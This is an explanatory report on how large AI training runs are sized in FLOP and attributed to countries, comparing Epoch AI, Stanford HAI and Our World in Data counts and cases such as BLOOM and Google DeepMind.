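# National Shares of Large AI Training Runs and How Runs Are Attributed to Countries

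## What is a large training run, and what could its nationality mean?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A language model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that together determine what text it produces for a given input. The weights start out random. During training, specialized chips run the model on text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a working model. Developers usually call this stage pretraining and follow it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies that led to good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI developer Anthropic,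 credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

Research groups publish counts of large models by country, and some laws impose duties that depend on where a developer is based. Both need a rule for assigning a training run to a country. The choice of rule is not obvious, because people in one country can direct a run on machines in a second country that are owned by a company from a third.

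### How large is large?

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. These are arithmetic steps on floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A run's size is the total number of these operations, not the number per second, which measures a chip's speed.

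Most of the thresholds in use are powers of ten. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of more than 3,600 AI models, calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) introduced the category with 81 confirmed models and another 86 that might have passed the threshold. It estimated that a run at the threshold costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so "large" includes many runs that a mid-sized company could afford. The database now flags 521 models as certainly or possibly at that scale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act also uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test for a "general-purpose" model, if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

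At a threshold a hundred times higher, 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk, whose developers have additional safety duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", which includes more than the longest single stretch of training. California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

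Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the five largest by training compute on the day of its release, so the threshold rises as developers build larger models. This definition has changed; in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), it covered the ten largest. A fixed threshold admits more models every year as computing gets cheaper, while a moving one keeps the group small. Neither kind of threshold measures how capable a model is.

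### Estimating the size of a run

Developers sometimes report a run's FLOP. When they do not, outsiders can calculate it in two ways. Llama 2 70B, which the American company Meta released in July 2023, is a good example because Meta documented it unusually well. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields of the database, contains both calculations.

One method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For each token of training text, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backward through the model to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per weight per token. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

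6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Some newer models, called "mixture of experts" models, use only some of their weights for each token, so only those weights count in the formula. By the same formula, a model with one billion weights would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the 10^23 threshold.

The other method starts from the machines. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for this model on Nvidia's A100, a chip with a top speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. No large run keeps its chips at top speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The fraction of the top speed that a run achieves is its utilization, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. With an assumed 40 percent, and 3,600 seconds to the hour:

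1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.1184 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The results differ by about 9 percent, and the assumed utilization could account for all of the difference, since the two figures would match at 43.5 percent. The hardware method would give 5.8 × 10^23 at 30 percent utilization and 9.7 × 10^23 at 50 percent. Because the estimate is so sensitive to utilization, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. The Commission's guidelines likewise accept two approaches, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*.

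Few models' training compute is as easy to estimate as Llama 2's. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it has 90 percent confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 30. Even a confident estimate can leave it unclear whether a model near the threshold counts as large-scale. If the estimate is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, the true value could be 0.7 × 10^23, which would put the model outside the large-scale class.

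The database has a compute figure for only 38 percent of its models, and some of the largest are among those without one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch AI can then use secondhand reports, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, or infer a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models of known size. That inference depends on developers getting similar results from similar amounts of compute. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less, the Chinese technology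 outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Random errors would partly cancel in a national total, but errors that consistently overestimate the compute of one country's leading developers would not.

### Runs and released models

Nobody outside the companies has a list of training runs. Datasets count released models instead, because a release leaves evidence in the form of a paper, a product, or downloadable weights. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documentation before a model enters the database. When a developer releases a family of models, the database prioritizes the one that used the most compute. Less prominent releases may take months to appear.

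It is hard to estimate how much this leaves out. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged that laboratories may train large models without disclosing them, and that they did not know how many such models they had missed. Some have since become known. 机器之心's report on Anthropic's disclosures describes three unreleased internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Outsiders know of these only because the two companies chose to publish data about them.

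Developers also spend money on computing for work that precedes a release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese developers, whose stock-market filings made the comparison possible, the shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. These figures are rough. The MiniMax share depends heavily on a single video model, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and falls to about 12 percent without that model's family.

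Denain and Wu measured spending, so their figures don't imply that nine in ten large runs are invisible. Research work tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual FLOP than of spending. Many experiments are also far too small to cross 10^23 FLOP. Still, a failed attempt at full scale, or a run that a developer repeated after finding a fault, can be as large as the run that succeeded, and a count of releases leaves it out.

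Conversely, a single pretraining run can be the basis for several releases. A developer may train an existing model further for a new purpose, which is known as fine-tuning. In Epoch AI's database, 709 records name a base model from which the listed model was developed. The base model may come from a different company in a different country. The point at which further training amounts to a new model is a matter of convention. For its own purposes, the European Commission gives a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

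National shares of released models may not be a fair guide to national shares of runs, because there is no particular reason to expect developers in every country to hide, abandon and reuse runs at the same rate.

### Four ways to assign a run to a country

Suppose a company with its head office in Paris develops a language model. Several co-authors of the technical paper work at a university in Montreal. The company trains the model in a Texas data center, on chips it rents from a Japanese firm. Each part of this example is ordinary, but the training run's nationality would differ under each of four rules, based on the developer's head office, the co-authors' institutions, the data center's location, and the chip owner's nationality.

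| Rule | The run belongs to | The Paris company's run | A purpose the rule might serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | the country where the developer has its headquarters | France | Legal reach over the developer |
| Affiliation | every country in which an institution of at least one author is based | France and Canada | Credit for skill |
| Location | the country where the machines stand | United States | Accounting for energy use |
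| Ownership | the home country of the company that owns the chips | Japan | Control of supply |

The headquarters rule suits a government that wants to know whom it can regulate, because the authorities where a company is based can usually reach its managers and records, wherever its computers are. The rule is also the simplest to apply, since the location of a head office is usually public. It is a cruder guide to where the expertise lies, because it leaves out the Montreal researchers.

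The affiliation rule assigns a run to the countries where its contributors' institutions are located, regardless of the contributors' citizenship, so a Canadian employee in a company's Paris office would count toward France. The rule treats a Montreal team that designed the whole model the same as a single Montreal co-author who advised on the data. It can also assign one run to more than one country, and it does not settle how much of the run each should get.

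For energy, a run is attributed to the place where its machines draw their power. Epoch AI estimates a run's power draw from the number of chips and the power rating of each, with allowances for the surrounding servers and for cooling. Its entry for Llama 2 70B lists 1,000 chips, a draw of about 796 kilowatts and a training time of 1,728 hours. If the machines drew that much throughout, the run consumed roughly 1.4 million kilowatt-hours. In the invented case, all the electricity comes from the Texas grid, and none of it appears in French or Canadian accounts. A run can also have more than one location, because a developer can spread it over several data centers, or pretrain a model at one site and carry out the reinforcement learning at another.

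The ownership rule identifies who could have prevented the run. The Japanese firm can decline to renew the lease, or its government may be able to tell it to decline. Renting on this scale is normal. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX has begun renting part of its data-center capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google. Those three companies are all American, so the headquarters and ownership rules would both attribute a run under one of these SpaceX leases to the United States. The two rules give different answers only when the company renting the capacity and the company that owns it are from different countries.

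The available data make some of the four rules easier to apply than others. Epoch AI's database has a field for the country or countries of the developing organization, which uses "Multinational" for organizations associated with several. It also has fields for chip type, number of chips and power draw, but none for the country where the chips were located or the company that owned them.

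## How many large models has each country produced, and who decides the country?

Published national counts use either the headquarters rule or the affiliation rule, and the best-known ones all rely on Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI publishes its own counts, Stanford HAI (a research institute at Stanford University) uses the database for its annual AI Index, and Our World in Data, an online publisher of statistics, charts the data. Agreement among the three is therefore weak evidence, since a model that Epoch AI has missed is missing from all of them. Their rankings still differ, with the United States leading in notable models and China in large-scale ones.

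### Notable models released in 2025

The AI Index counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI's staff select for their influence, performance, use or cost. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI used a copy of Epoch AI's database dated February 12, 2026. It attributed 50 of the notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

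Stanford HAI follows the affiliation rule and can count a model in full for each country involved, so the national figures may add up to more than the number of models. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) charts a combined 62 notable models for seven countries in 2024 but counts only 61 in total for that year.

In the 2026 edition, by contrast, the seven published figures for 2025 add up to 89, fewer than the 95 notable models counted in the same chapter. According to a footnote, the country chart covers only selected areas, and Stanford HAI does not identify the rest. At least six models have no recorded connection with any of the seven places, and the number is higher if the 89 includes joint models counted more than once. The missing models do not seem to be European, since another chart gives Europe two models, which the French and British models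 account for. Some may come from countries like Israel and Saudi Arabia, which had one model each in the previous edition. Others may have no country in the underlying data. In Epoch AI's database, the country field is blank for 91 of 3,731 models, and the label "Multinational" does not name a country either.

A few companies account for much of each national total. OpenAI alone released 19 of the 95 models, about twice as many as South Korea, Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom combined. Alibaba released 11, more than a third of China's total. LG AI Research released four, which largely explains South Korea's third place. If OpenAI had released fewer, larger updates in 2025, the American total would have been noticeably lower without any change in the country's abilities.

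### Large-scale models since 2020

Epoch AI's own chart selects models by size rather than importance, including every model with known or estimated training compute above 10^23 FLOP. It gives a running total for each country from 2020 to early September 2025. A model counts toward a country if all its developers are there, and as "Multinational" if they are in different countries. A company with offices around the world counts toward the country of its headquarters. "Other" covers single countries without their own line, such as France or South Korea.

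The series in the chart are stacked, so each figure in the table of values behind it includes all the ones before it. The table's last entries are China 169, United States 320, Multinational 383, Other 444 and United Kingdom 453. The last figure, 453, is therefore the number of models in the whole chart, not the British count. The American count is 320 minus China's 169, or 151.

The table's history confirms this reading. The last series rises by about one with almost every new row, as a running total of all models should. Over a few days in September 2024, China's figure rose from 85.3 to 93.0, and the other four series rose by 7.7 to 8.0 in the same rows. Five separate national counts would be unlikely to rise together like this, but in a stack, new Chinese models raise every line above China's. Subtraction gives an American count of exactly 92 both before and after the jump.

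Subtracting at four dates gives the following counts. The published values are smoothed and contain fractions, so each count could be off by about one.

| Date | United States | China | Multinational | Other single countries | United Kingdom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 44 |
| End of 2023 | 50 | 49 | 27 | 31 | 6 | 163 |
| End of 2024 | 109 | 107 | 52 | 52 | 9 | 329 |
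| September 2025 | 151 | 169 | 63 | 61 | 9 | 453 |

By September 2025, China had produced 37 percent of all large-scale models, the United States 33 percent, multinational groups 14 percent, other single countries 13 percent and the United Kingdom 2 percent. China had nearly closed its gap with the United States in 2023, when its count rose from 4 to 49. The two countries then stayed about level until 2025, when China added about 62 models in a little over eight months and the United States about 42.

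China's lead of 18 models is small, and it is uncertain because the chart includes only models for which Epoch AI has a compute figure. Publishing a model's weights reveals how many it has, which is one of the two numbers needed to calculate the compute used to train it. Chinese developers have been more likely to do this. In April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues first published the dataset, 12 of the 19 Chinese models had downloadable weights, compared with 26 of the other 62. Several of the largest American developers disclose much less, and Rahman and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude 3, for example, because they had no compute estimate for it. Their separate list of unconfirmed models also contained non-American ones, and including it moved both Alibaba and Anthropic up the ranking of developers. Still, the lack of estimates could plausibly exclude more American models than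 Chinese ones.

### A caption that contradicts its chart

According to Epoch AI's caption for the same chart, the United States developed over half of known large-scale models and China a quarter, but the chart's values put the American share at a third and the Chinese share at well over a third. Multinational models cannot explain the difference, because counting all 63 of them as American would give the United States only 214 of 453 models, or 47 percent. The American share in the chart peaked at about 40 percent in mid-2023.

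The wording dates from April 2024, when it was correct. Rahman and colleagues attributed 43 of their 81 models to the United States (53 percent) and 19 to China (23 percent). The same sentences appear in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), the October version of the page, which adds that the European Union had 14 models and the United Kingdom 6. In the current caption, the numbers for the United States and China are 45 and 42, but the words "over half" and "a quarter" have not changed. Most likely, software updates the numbers and nobody has revised the words around them. The October 2024 page seems to contain a similar error, since it gives the number of large-scale models with downloadable weights as zero under a heading that says almost half have them.

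The caption's count of 42 British models also conflicts with the 9 in the chart, probably because the caption includes models that British developers made jointly with others. The count of 45 models for the European Union may also include joint models. The chart shows a total of 61 models from single countries other than the United States, China and the United Kingdom. If 45 of those were from the European Union, only 16 would remain for Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel, the Gulf states and all other countries.

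The chart is the better source for the overall shares because Epoch AI calculates it from individual records using a procedure it has published. Quoting the caption for those shares would apply a finding about 81 models to 453.

### How the datasets word their rules

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data on models above 10^23 FLOP and splits up the "Other" class so that each smaller country has its own line. Its two descriptions of how it assigns models to countries do not quite agree. The short definition uses the location of the "primary organization" with which a model's authors are affiliated, which would give each model one country. The note on data processing describes a tally by the location of the researchers' institutions, in which one model can count toward several countries.

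Suppose a company in Seoul and a university in Toronto develop a model together, and the company leads the work. The model is South Korean under the short definition. It counts once for South Korea and once for Canada under the processing note. It counts as "Multinational" in Epoch AI's chart and adds to neither country's total.

Our World in Data's list of categories also includes "Multinational", which fits neither description, because a model with one primary organization would not need the label and a model that counts for several countries would appear under their names. This suggests that Our World in Data uses Epoch AI's country labels unchanged. The chart's downloadable data includes a separate total for all large-scale systems. If the categories add up to more than that total, joint models are counted more than once.

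| Count | Models covered | Date of the data | What decides the country | A model from two countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Notable models released in 2025 | February 12, 2026 | The institution of any author | Counts fully for both |
| Epoch AI | Models above 10^23 FLOP since 2020 | Early September 2025 | The developer's headquarters | Goes into "Multinational" |
| Our World in Data | Models above 10^23 FLOP since 2019 | May 13, 2026 | The primary organization, or all the researchers' institutions | Counts for one or for both, depending on the description |

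The AI Index and Epoch AI may attribute models to countries in more similar ways than their wording implies. Epoch AI's database links countries to organizations and has no field for each author's institution or office. Unless Stanford HAI looks this up separately, its count by author affiliation is a count by organization. The British figure also suggests this. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, by a tally that includes its London-based subsidiary DeepMind, yet the United Kingdom's total from all developers is one.

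Epoch AI uses "Multinational" in two senses. Its chart explanation applies the term to a model whose developers come from different countries, while its database guide applies it to an organization associated with several countries, which could be a single company. The chart's rule would assign that company to the country of its headquarters, so the same model could be classed as multinational or as belonging to one country.

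### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China, but the datasets treat it as a separate place. It has a separate bar in Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 and a separate line in Our World in Data's chart. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND, reprinted the Our World in Data chart with an added footnote explaining that Hong Kong is not an independent country. Epoch AI's chart does not show Hong Kong. Since Our World in Data's labels apparently come from Epoch AI, Epoch AI's chart probably includes a model from a Hong Kong university under "Other", and one developed with a partner in Beijing under "Multinational". The chart's total for China would then exclude both models, even though some readers might consider them Chinese.

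Counting Hong Kong as part of China would raise China's 2025 count of notable models from 30 to at most 31. The count would stay at 30 if Hong Kong's model had a mainland co-author and so already counts for China. The list of developers for that year includes the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Shenzhen Research Institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with one model each. The institute is in mainland China but belongs to a university in Hong Kong, so its model would count as Chinese if the institute's own address decides and as Hong Kong's if the parent university's does.

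### South Korea, France, Canada and other small producers

Few sources publish exact figures for countries outside the top two. The table below compares the two latest editions of the AI Index with the original large-scale dataset. A dash means the country does not appear in the published chart, though it may still have had models.

| Place | Notable models of 2024 (data from March 2025) | Notable models of 2025 (data from February 2026) | Large-scale models, all years (data from March 2024) |
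|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| France | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | – | 1 | 6 |
| Israel | 1 | – | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | – | 0 |
| Hong Kong | – | 1 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | 2 |
| Germany, Japan, Russia and Finland | – | – | 1 each |

The last column covers only models that a country's developers made without foreign partners. Eleven countries had such a large-scale model in March 2024, although Rahman and colleagues described their dataset as spanning 18. The other seven presumably took part only in joint projects, so Canadians may have worked on large models even though the column shows zero for Canada.

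The group has since grown. Our World in Data's list had 17 places in January 2026, including Australia, Singapore and Switzerland, and 20 by August, when it also included Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. But in Epoch AI's chart, the combined share of large-scale models from single countries other than the United States, China and the United Kingdom fell from 19 percent at the end of 2023 to 13 percent in September 2025.

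The totals are so small that a single release can reorder the ranking. The first two columns come from different copies of the database, so differences between them don't reliably show change over time. South Korea's rise from one to five may partly reflect 2024 models that Epoch AI had not yet recorded in March 2025.

### Why old counts keep changing

Epoch AI continually adds models to past years, and it sometimes removes the "notable" label from old ones. Stanford HAI warns in both editions that its annual totals may not match those it published before. The differences are large:

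| Release year | Notable models in the 2025 edition | Notable models in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | not yet covered | 95 |

The total for 2024 rose by 37 in the eleven months between the two copies of the database, which explains an apparent contradiction between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition listed 40 notable models for the United States and 15 for China in 2024. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI lists 50 and 30 for 2025 but writes that releases declined in all major geographic areas. That can be true only if the revised 2024 figures are higher than those for 2025, which means at least 51 for the United States and at least 31 for China.

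On the revised figures, China's output of notable models fell slightly in 2025. Its share did not rise, because it was already at least 31 of 98 models, or 32 percent, in 2024. Comparing the two editions without the revisions would wrongly show China's output doubling and its share rising from 25 to 32 percent. The American share may not have fallen, since the revised figure for 2024 could be as low as 52 percent, although the two editions show a drop from 66 to 53 percent.

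The worldwide decline is doubtful for the same reason. In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models appeared to fall 42 percent, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs and the growing difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. In the later data, the drop is only 18 percent, from 119 to 98, so more than half of the decline came from incomplete records. A few late additions would reverse the latest fall, from 98 to 95.

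The downward revisions for 2018 to 2020 need another explanation, which may be that Epoch AI tightened its definition of a highly cited model. Its documentation requires more than 5,000 citations, while the FAQ on its main database page still gives the threshold as 1,000. A stricter threshold would mostly affect older research models, which qualified through citations and never had a million users or a million-dollar budget. Epoch AI's public changelog doesn't establish the cause of the revisions, because its three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, don't mention the citation threshold or a change in how the database assigns countries.

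The large-scale dataset has changed even more. For the end of March 2024, these are the counts that Rahman and colleagues published at the time and the counts for the same date in the later chart:

| | United States | China | Multinational | Other | United Kingdom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in April 2024 | 43 | 19 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 81 |
| In the chart that runs to September 2025 | 64 | 65 | 33 | 33 | 6 | about 202 |

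Epoch AI had found or estimated the compute of more than a hundred additional models from the same period. The American count grew by half and the Chinese count more than tripled, so an American lead of more than two to one became a tie. Some of the growth in "Multinational" may come from relabeling, since the later chart has 15 such models by the end of 2022, while the original dataset had only 3 across all years.

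Later additions to both datasets raised China's count by a much larger proportion than the American count. China's count at least doubled for the notable models of 2024 and more than tripled for large-scale models up to March 2024. These are only two cases, and Epoch AI's searches may have improved since. But if the pattern continues, any new count will understate China's share, most of all for the most recent year.

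### What the filters and searches leave out

In 2025, China led the count of large-scale models, adding about 62 by early September while the United States added about 42. The United States led the count of notable models, with 50 over the whole year to China's 30. Even if all 30 of China's notable models were also large-scale, they would make up less than half of its large-scale models. The two counts differ mainly because they include different models, and the rule for assigning models to countries has little effect.

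To be notable, a model must meet at least one of Epoch AI's criteria, which are the citation threshold, more than one million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical significance, high training cost, or a judgment by Epoch AI's staff that the model is equally important. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 prices or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. If the record were $500 million, a model would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost. The threshold therefore rises with spending by the richest developers, most of them American, and a company elsewhere can stop meeting it even if its own budget hasn't shrunk.

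To judge performance, Epoch AI normally looks for a leading result on a recognized benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The benchmark must have at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or an associated paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Widely used English tests easily meet these conditions. The best model for Korean legal questions might have no qualifying benchmark to lead, although Epoch AI's staff can accept other convincing evidence. A model that serves one small country is also unlikely to reach a million monthly users.

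The size threshold avoids these judgments, but it makes national totals depend heavily on how developers release their models. China's total rose by about eight models within a few days in September 2024, apparently because one or two developers published several versions at once. Each version above 10^23 FLOP can add one to the national total, as much as a model that another company spent a year on. Epoch AI limits this by preferring the largest version, but it includes others if it considers them notable in their own right.

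Either filter covers only models that Epoch AI has found. Stanford HAI cautioned in the 2025 edition that the selection may overlook releases from countries that receive less coverage, and asked readers to report missing models. Much of the search for notable models relies on literature reviews, leading conferences, well-known laboratories and the bibliographies of important papers, which all favor researchers who publish in English.

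Rahman and colleagues tried to correct for this in the large-scale dataset. They chose 15 languages other than English, among them Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and translated three to six AI-related keywords into each. They then went through the first 100 results for every keyword on the most popular search engine for that language. They also checked two leaderboards that rank models on Chinese-language tests. The Chinese search was among the most productive. On Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models they had not known about, which suggests that a count from English sources alone would have missed a good part of China's output.

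To keep the dataset current, an automated search originally covered news articles in five of the 15 languages each month, so each language came up once every three months. Epoch AI now describes a weekly automated search through Google, which its staff supplement by hand. Bulgarian, Polish and Ukrainian were not among the original 15 languages, and their countries joined Our World in Data's list only in 2026. That may be when their developers first trained models of this size. But Finnish was not among the 15 either, and Finland was in the dataset from the start, so Epoch AI can find models by other routes, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Those routes work best for developers who publish their weights. A large model trained for business customers in a language outside the list could be missing from every national count if its developer releases neither weights nor a paper.

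## Who gets the credit when a model comes from more than one country?

A model can have ties to several countries because organizations in different countries developed it together, because the company that developed it has laboratories in several countries, or because its developer started from weights that someone abroad had trained. Published counts often treat joint projects and international companies alike, and mostly ignore where the starting weights came from.

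There are enough multinational models to change the rankings. By September 2025, Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models included 63 of them, more than three times China's lead over the United States.

### BLOOM, a joint project

BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, is an extreme case of joint development. It came from BigScience, a research collaboration of more than 1,200 people coordinated by the company Hugging Face. The project's technical paper reports participants from 38 countries, with the largest group from the United States, while Hugging Face's announcement mentions more than 70 countries. BLOOM trained for about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. French research bodies donated the computing time, worth an estimated €3 million.

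The model has 176 billion weights and trained on about 366 billion tokens, so the usual formula puts the run at nearly four times the large-scale threshold:

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) = 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

BLOOM counts as a French run under both the location and ownership rules. The headquarters rule is hard to apply because BigScience had no head office and Hugging Face has major offices in both New York and Paris. The affiliation rule credits BLOOM to several dozen countries but does not determine each country's share.

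### Whole and fractional counting

People who compile statistics on scientific publishing have long had the same problem with papers whose authors work in different countries. Whole counting credits each country with a full paper, while fractional counting divides one paper among them. The Nature Index, a ranking of research output, publishes both. Its "Count" gives a country one point for any article with at least one author there, and its "Share" splits each article equally among all its authors. A third method, straight counting, gives the whole paper to the lead author's country.

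One of Our World in Data's descriptions of its chart assigns each model to its "primary organization", which is straight counting. The other lets one model count for several countries, which is whole counting. Both descriptions were still on the page in September 2026.

The argument for whole counting is that contributions to a joint project are often indivisible. BLOOM would not have existed in the same form without the French supercomputer or the people who assembled its multilingual training text, and it is hard to say what fraction of the model each contributed. Whole counting also requires only a list of countries, and a country's total doesn't fall when its researchers take on foreign partners. But the national counts add up to more than the number of models. Using the 38 countries in the technical paper, BLOOM alone would add 38 to the sum, and a country with one participant would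 get as much credit as France. Whole counting shows how many models a country took part in, but it is a poor basis for calculating a country's share of the world's models.

Fractional counting is better for percentages because the national figures add up to the number of models, but someone has to choose how to divide each model. Suppose two American companies and a French laboratory develop a model, and the paper has 90 American authors and 10 French ones. The American share is one-half if each country counts equally, two-thirds if each organization does, and nine-tenths if each author does. Dividing BLOOM equally among the participating countries would give each one 0.026 of the model. Dividing it by participant would favor the United States, and neither method would reflect that France supplied the computer.

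Another option is to ignore small contributions. Epoch AI already does this when it classifies models by sector, labeling a model an industry–academia collaboration only if at least 30 percent of the authors come from each sector. It has no similar minimum for countries, but if it did, the model in the example would count as American, because only 10 percent of its authors are French. Applying such a minimum would take a lot of work, since the database lists the authors' names for 73 percent of models but doesn't list where they worked.

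### Google DeepMind

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an AI research group based mainly in California. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London and research staff in both the UK and the US. Its owner's head office is in California.

The headquarters rule therefore gives two answers, depending on whether the laboratory or its parent company counts as the developer. Rahman and colleagues classified DeepMind as British until the April 2023 merger and Google DeepMind as multinational afterward. Work by a London team thus stopped counting toward the British total after the merger, even if the team had not moved.

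In their original dataset, which ran to March 2024, this choice largely determined the British result. DeepMind had developed all six British models, and Google DeepMind two of the three multinational ones. Crediting every model to the country of its owner's head office would have left the United Kingdom with no large-scale models and given the United States 51 of the 81 instead of 43, raising its share from 53 to 63 percent. Using the laboratory's own head office would have given the United Kingdom eight instead of six.

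Epoch AI's chart assigns models from other companies with laboratories abroad to the country of the company's headquarters instead of labeling them "Multinational." Llama 2, for example, is listed only under the United States in Epoch AI's database, although Hugo Touvron, the first author on its paper, worked at Meta's laboratory in Paris. Epoch AI acknowledges that this rule may understate the contributions of countries that have produced few large models. France is one example, since the chart does not show its part in Llama 2.

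### Are Britain's missing 33 models joint ones?

The caption of Epoch AI's chart credits the United Kingdom with 42 large-scale models, but the chart itself shows only about 9. The most likely explanation is that the caption includes models developed jointly with other countries, and that most of these are Google DeepMind's.

Older versions of the caption support the first half of this explanation. In October 2024, Epoch AI's caption put the British total at 6, close to the roughly 7 purely British models that the chart shows for that date. By September 18, 2025, the total in the caption had risen to 41. Over those eleven months, the chart gained about 2 purely British models and 15 multinational ones. Even if all 15 had a British developer, new releases would have raised the total only to about 23, so the caption must have begun to include joint models that were already in the database.

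Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not record such a change, but the database's country field can list several countries for one model. If software counts a model as British whenever that field includes the United Kingdom, the caption's British total will include joint models, even though the chart puts them in a separate class.

The release dates are reasonably consistent with Google DeepMind having made 33 of the 63 multinational models. About 17 came out before the merger and about 46 after it, enough to include all 33. Google DeepMind would then have released slightly more than one large model a month between April 2023 and September 2025. Stanford HAI counts 12 notable models from Google in 2025, which is a similar pace, though not all notable models are large-scale. The chart still shows five purely British models from before the merger, so Epoch AI does not seem to have reclassified DeepMind's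 earlier work as multinational.

The number of joint models could be slightly lower than 33. Rahman and colleagues reported that the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. Both date from 2017, before the chart begins. If the caption includes them, 31 joint models remain. Some of those could come from British universities or start-ups with foreign partners, which may not be American. Neither the chart nor the caption names the models, so the evidence supports attributing most of the joint models to Google DeepMind, but not an exact number.

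The British share of the 453 models depends more heavily on one company than any other large producer's share does. It is 2 percent if joint models do not count, 9 percent if each counts in full, and about 6 percent if the United Kingdom gets half the credit for each of the 33 joint models.

### One British model in 2025

The AI Index credits the United Kingdom with one notable model released in 2025. One would expect a higher figure, because Stanford HAI counts by author affiliation and Google DeepMind has its head office in London, so many of Google's 12 models are likely to have British authors. If all 12 had at least one, the United Kingdom would have had 12 or 13 models, more than twice South Korea's 5, and ranked third in the world.

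These models probably counted for at least one country rather than carrying only the label "Multinational". Besides Google, the chart of developers lists seven American organizations: OpenAI with 19 models, Anthropic with 7, xAI with 5, Meta and the University of Illinois with 3 each, Nvidia with 2 and the Allen Institute for AI with 1. Together they account for at most 40 models, but the American total is 50, so at least ten more must have come from Google or from American developers missing from the chart.

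Developers missing from the chart are unlikely to account for ten models. The chart's 20 organizations have 90 of the 95 models worldwide, which leaves about five for all other developers combined. That number could be higher if many of the 90 are joint models that appear under two organizations. Still, most of Google's models almost certainly counted as American, and at most one as British.

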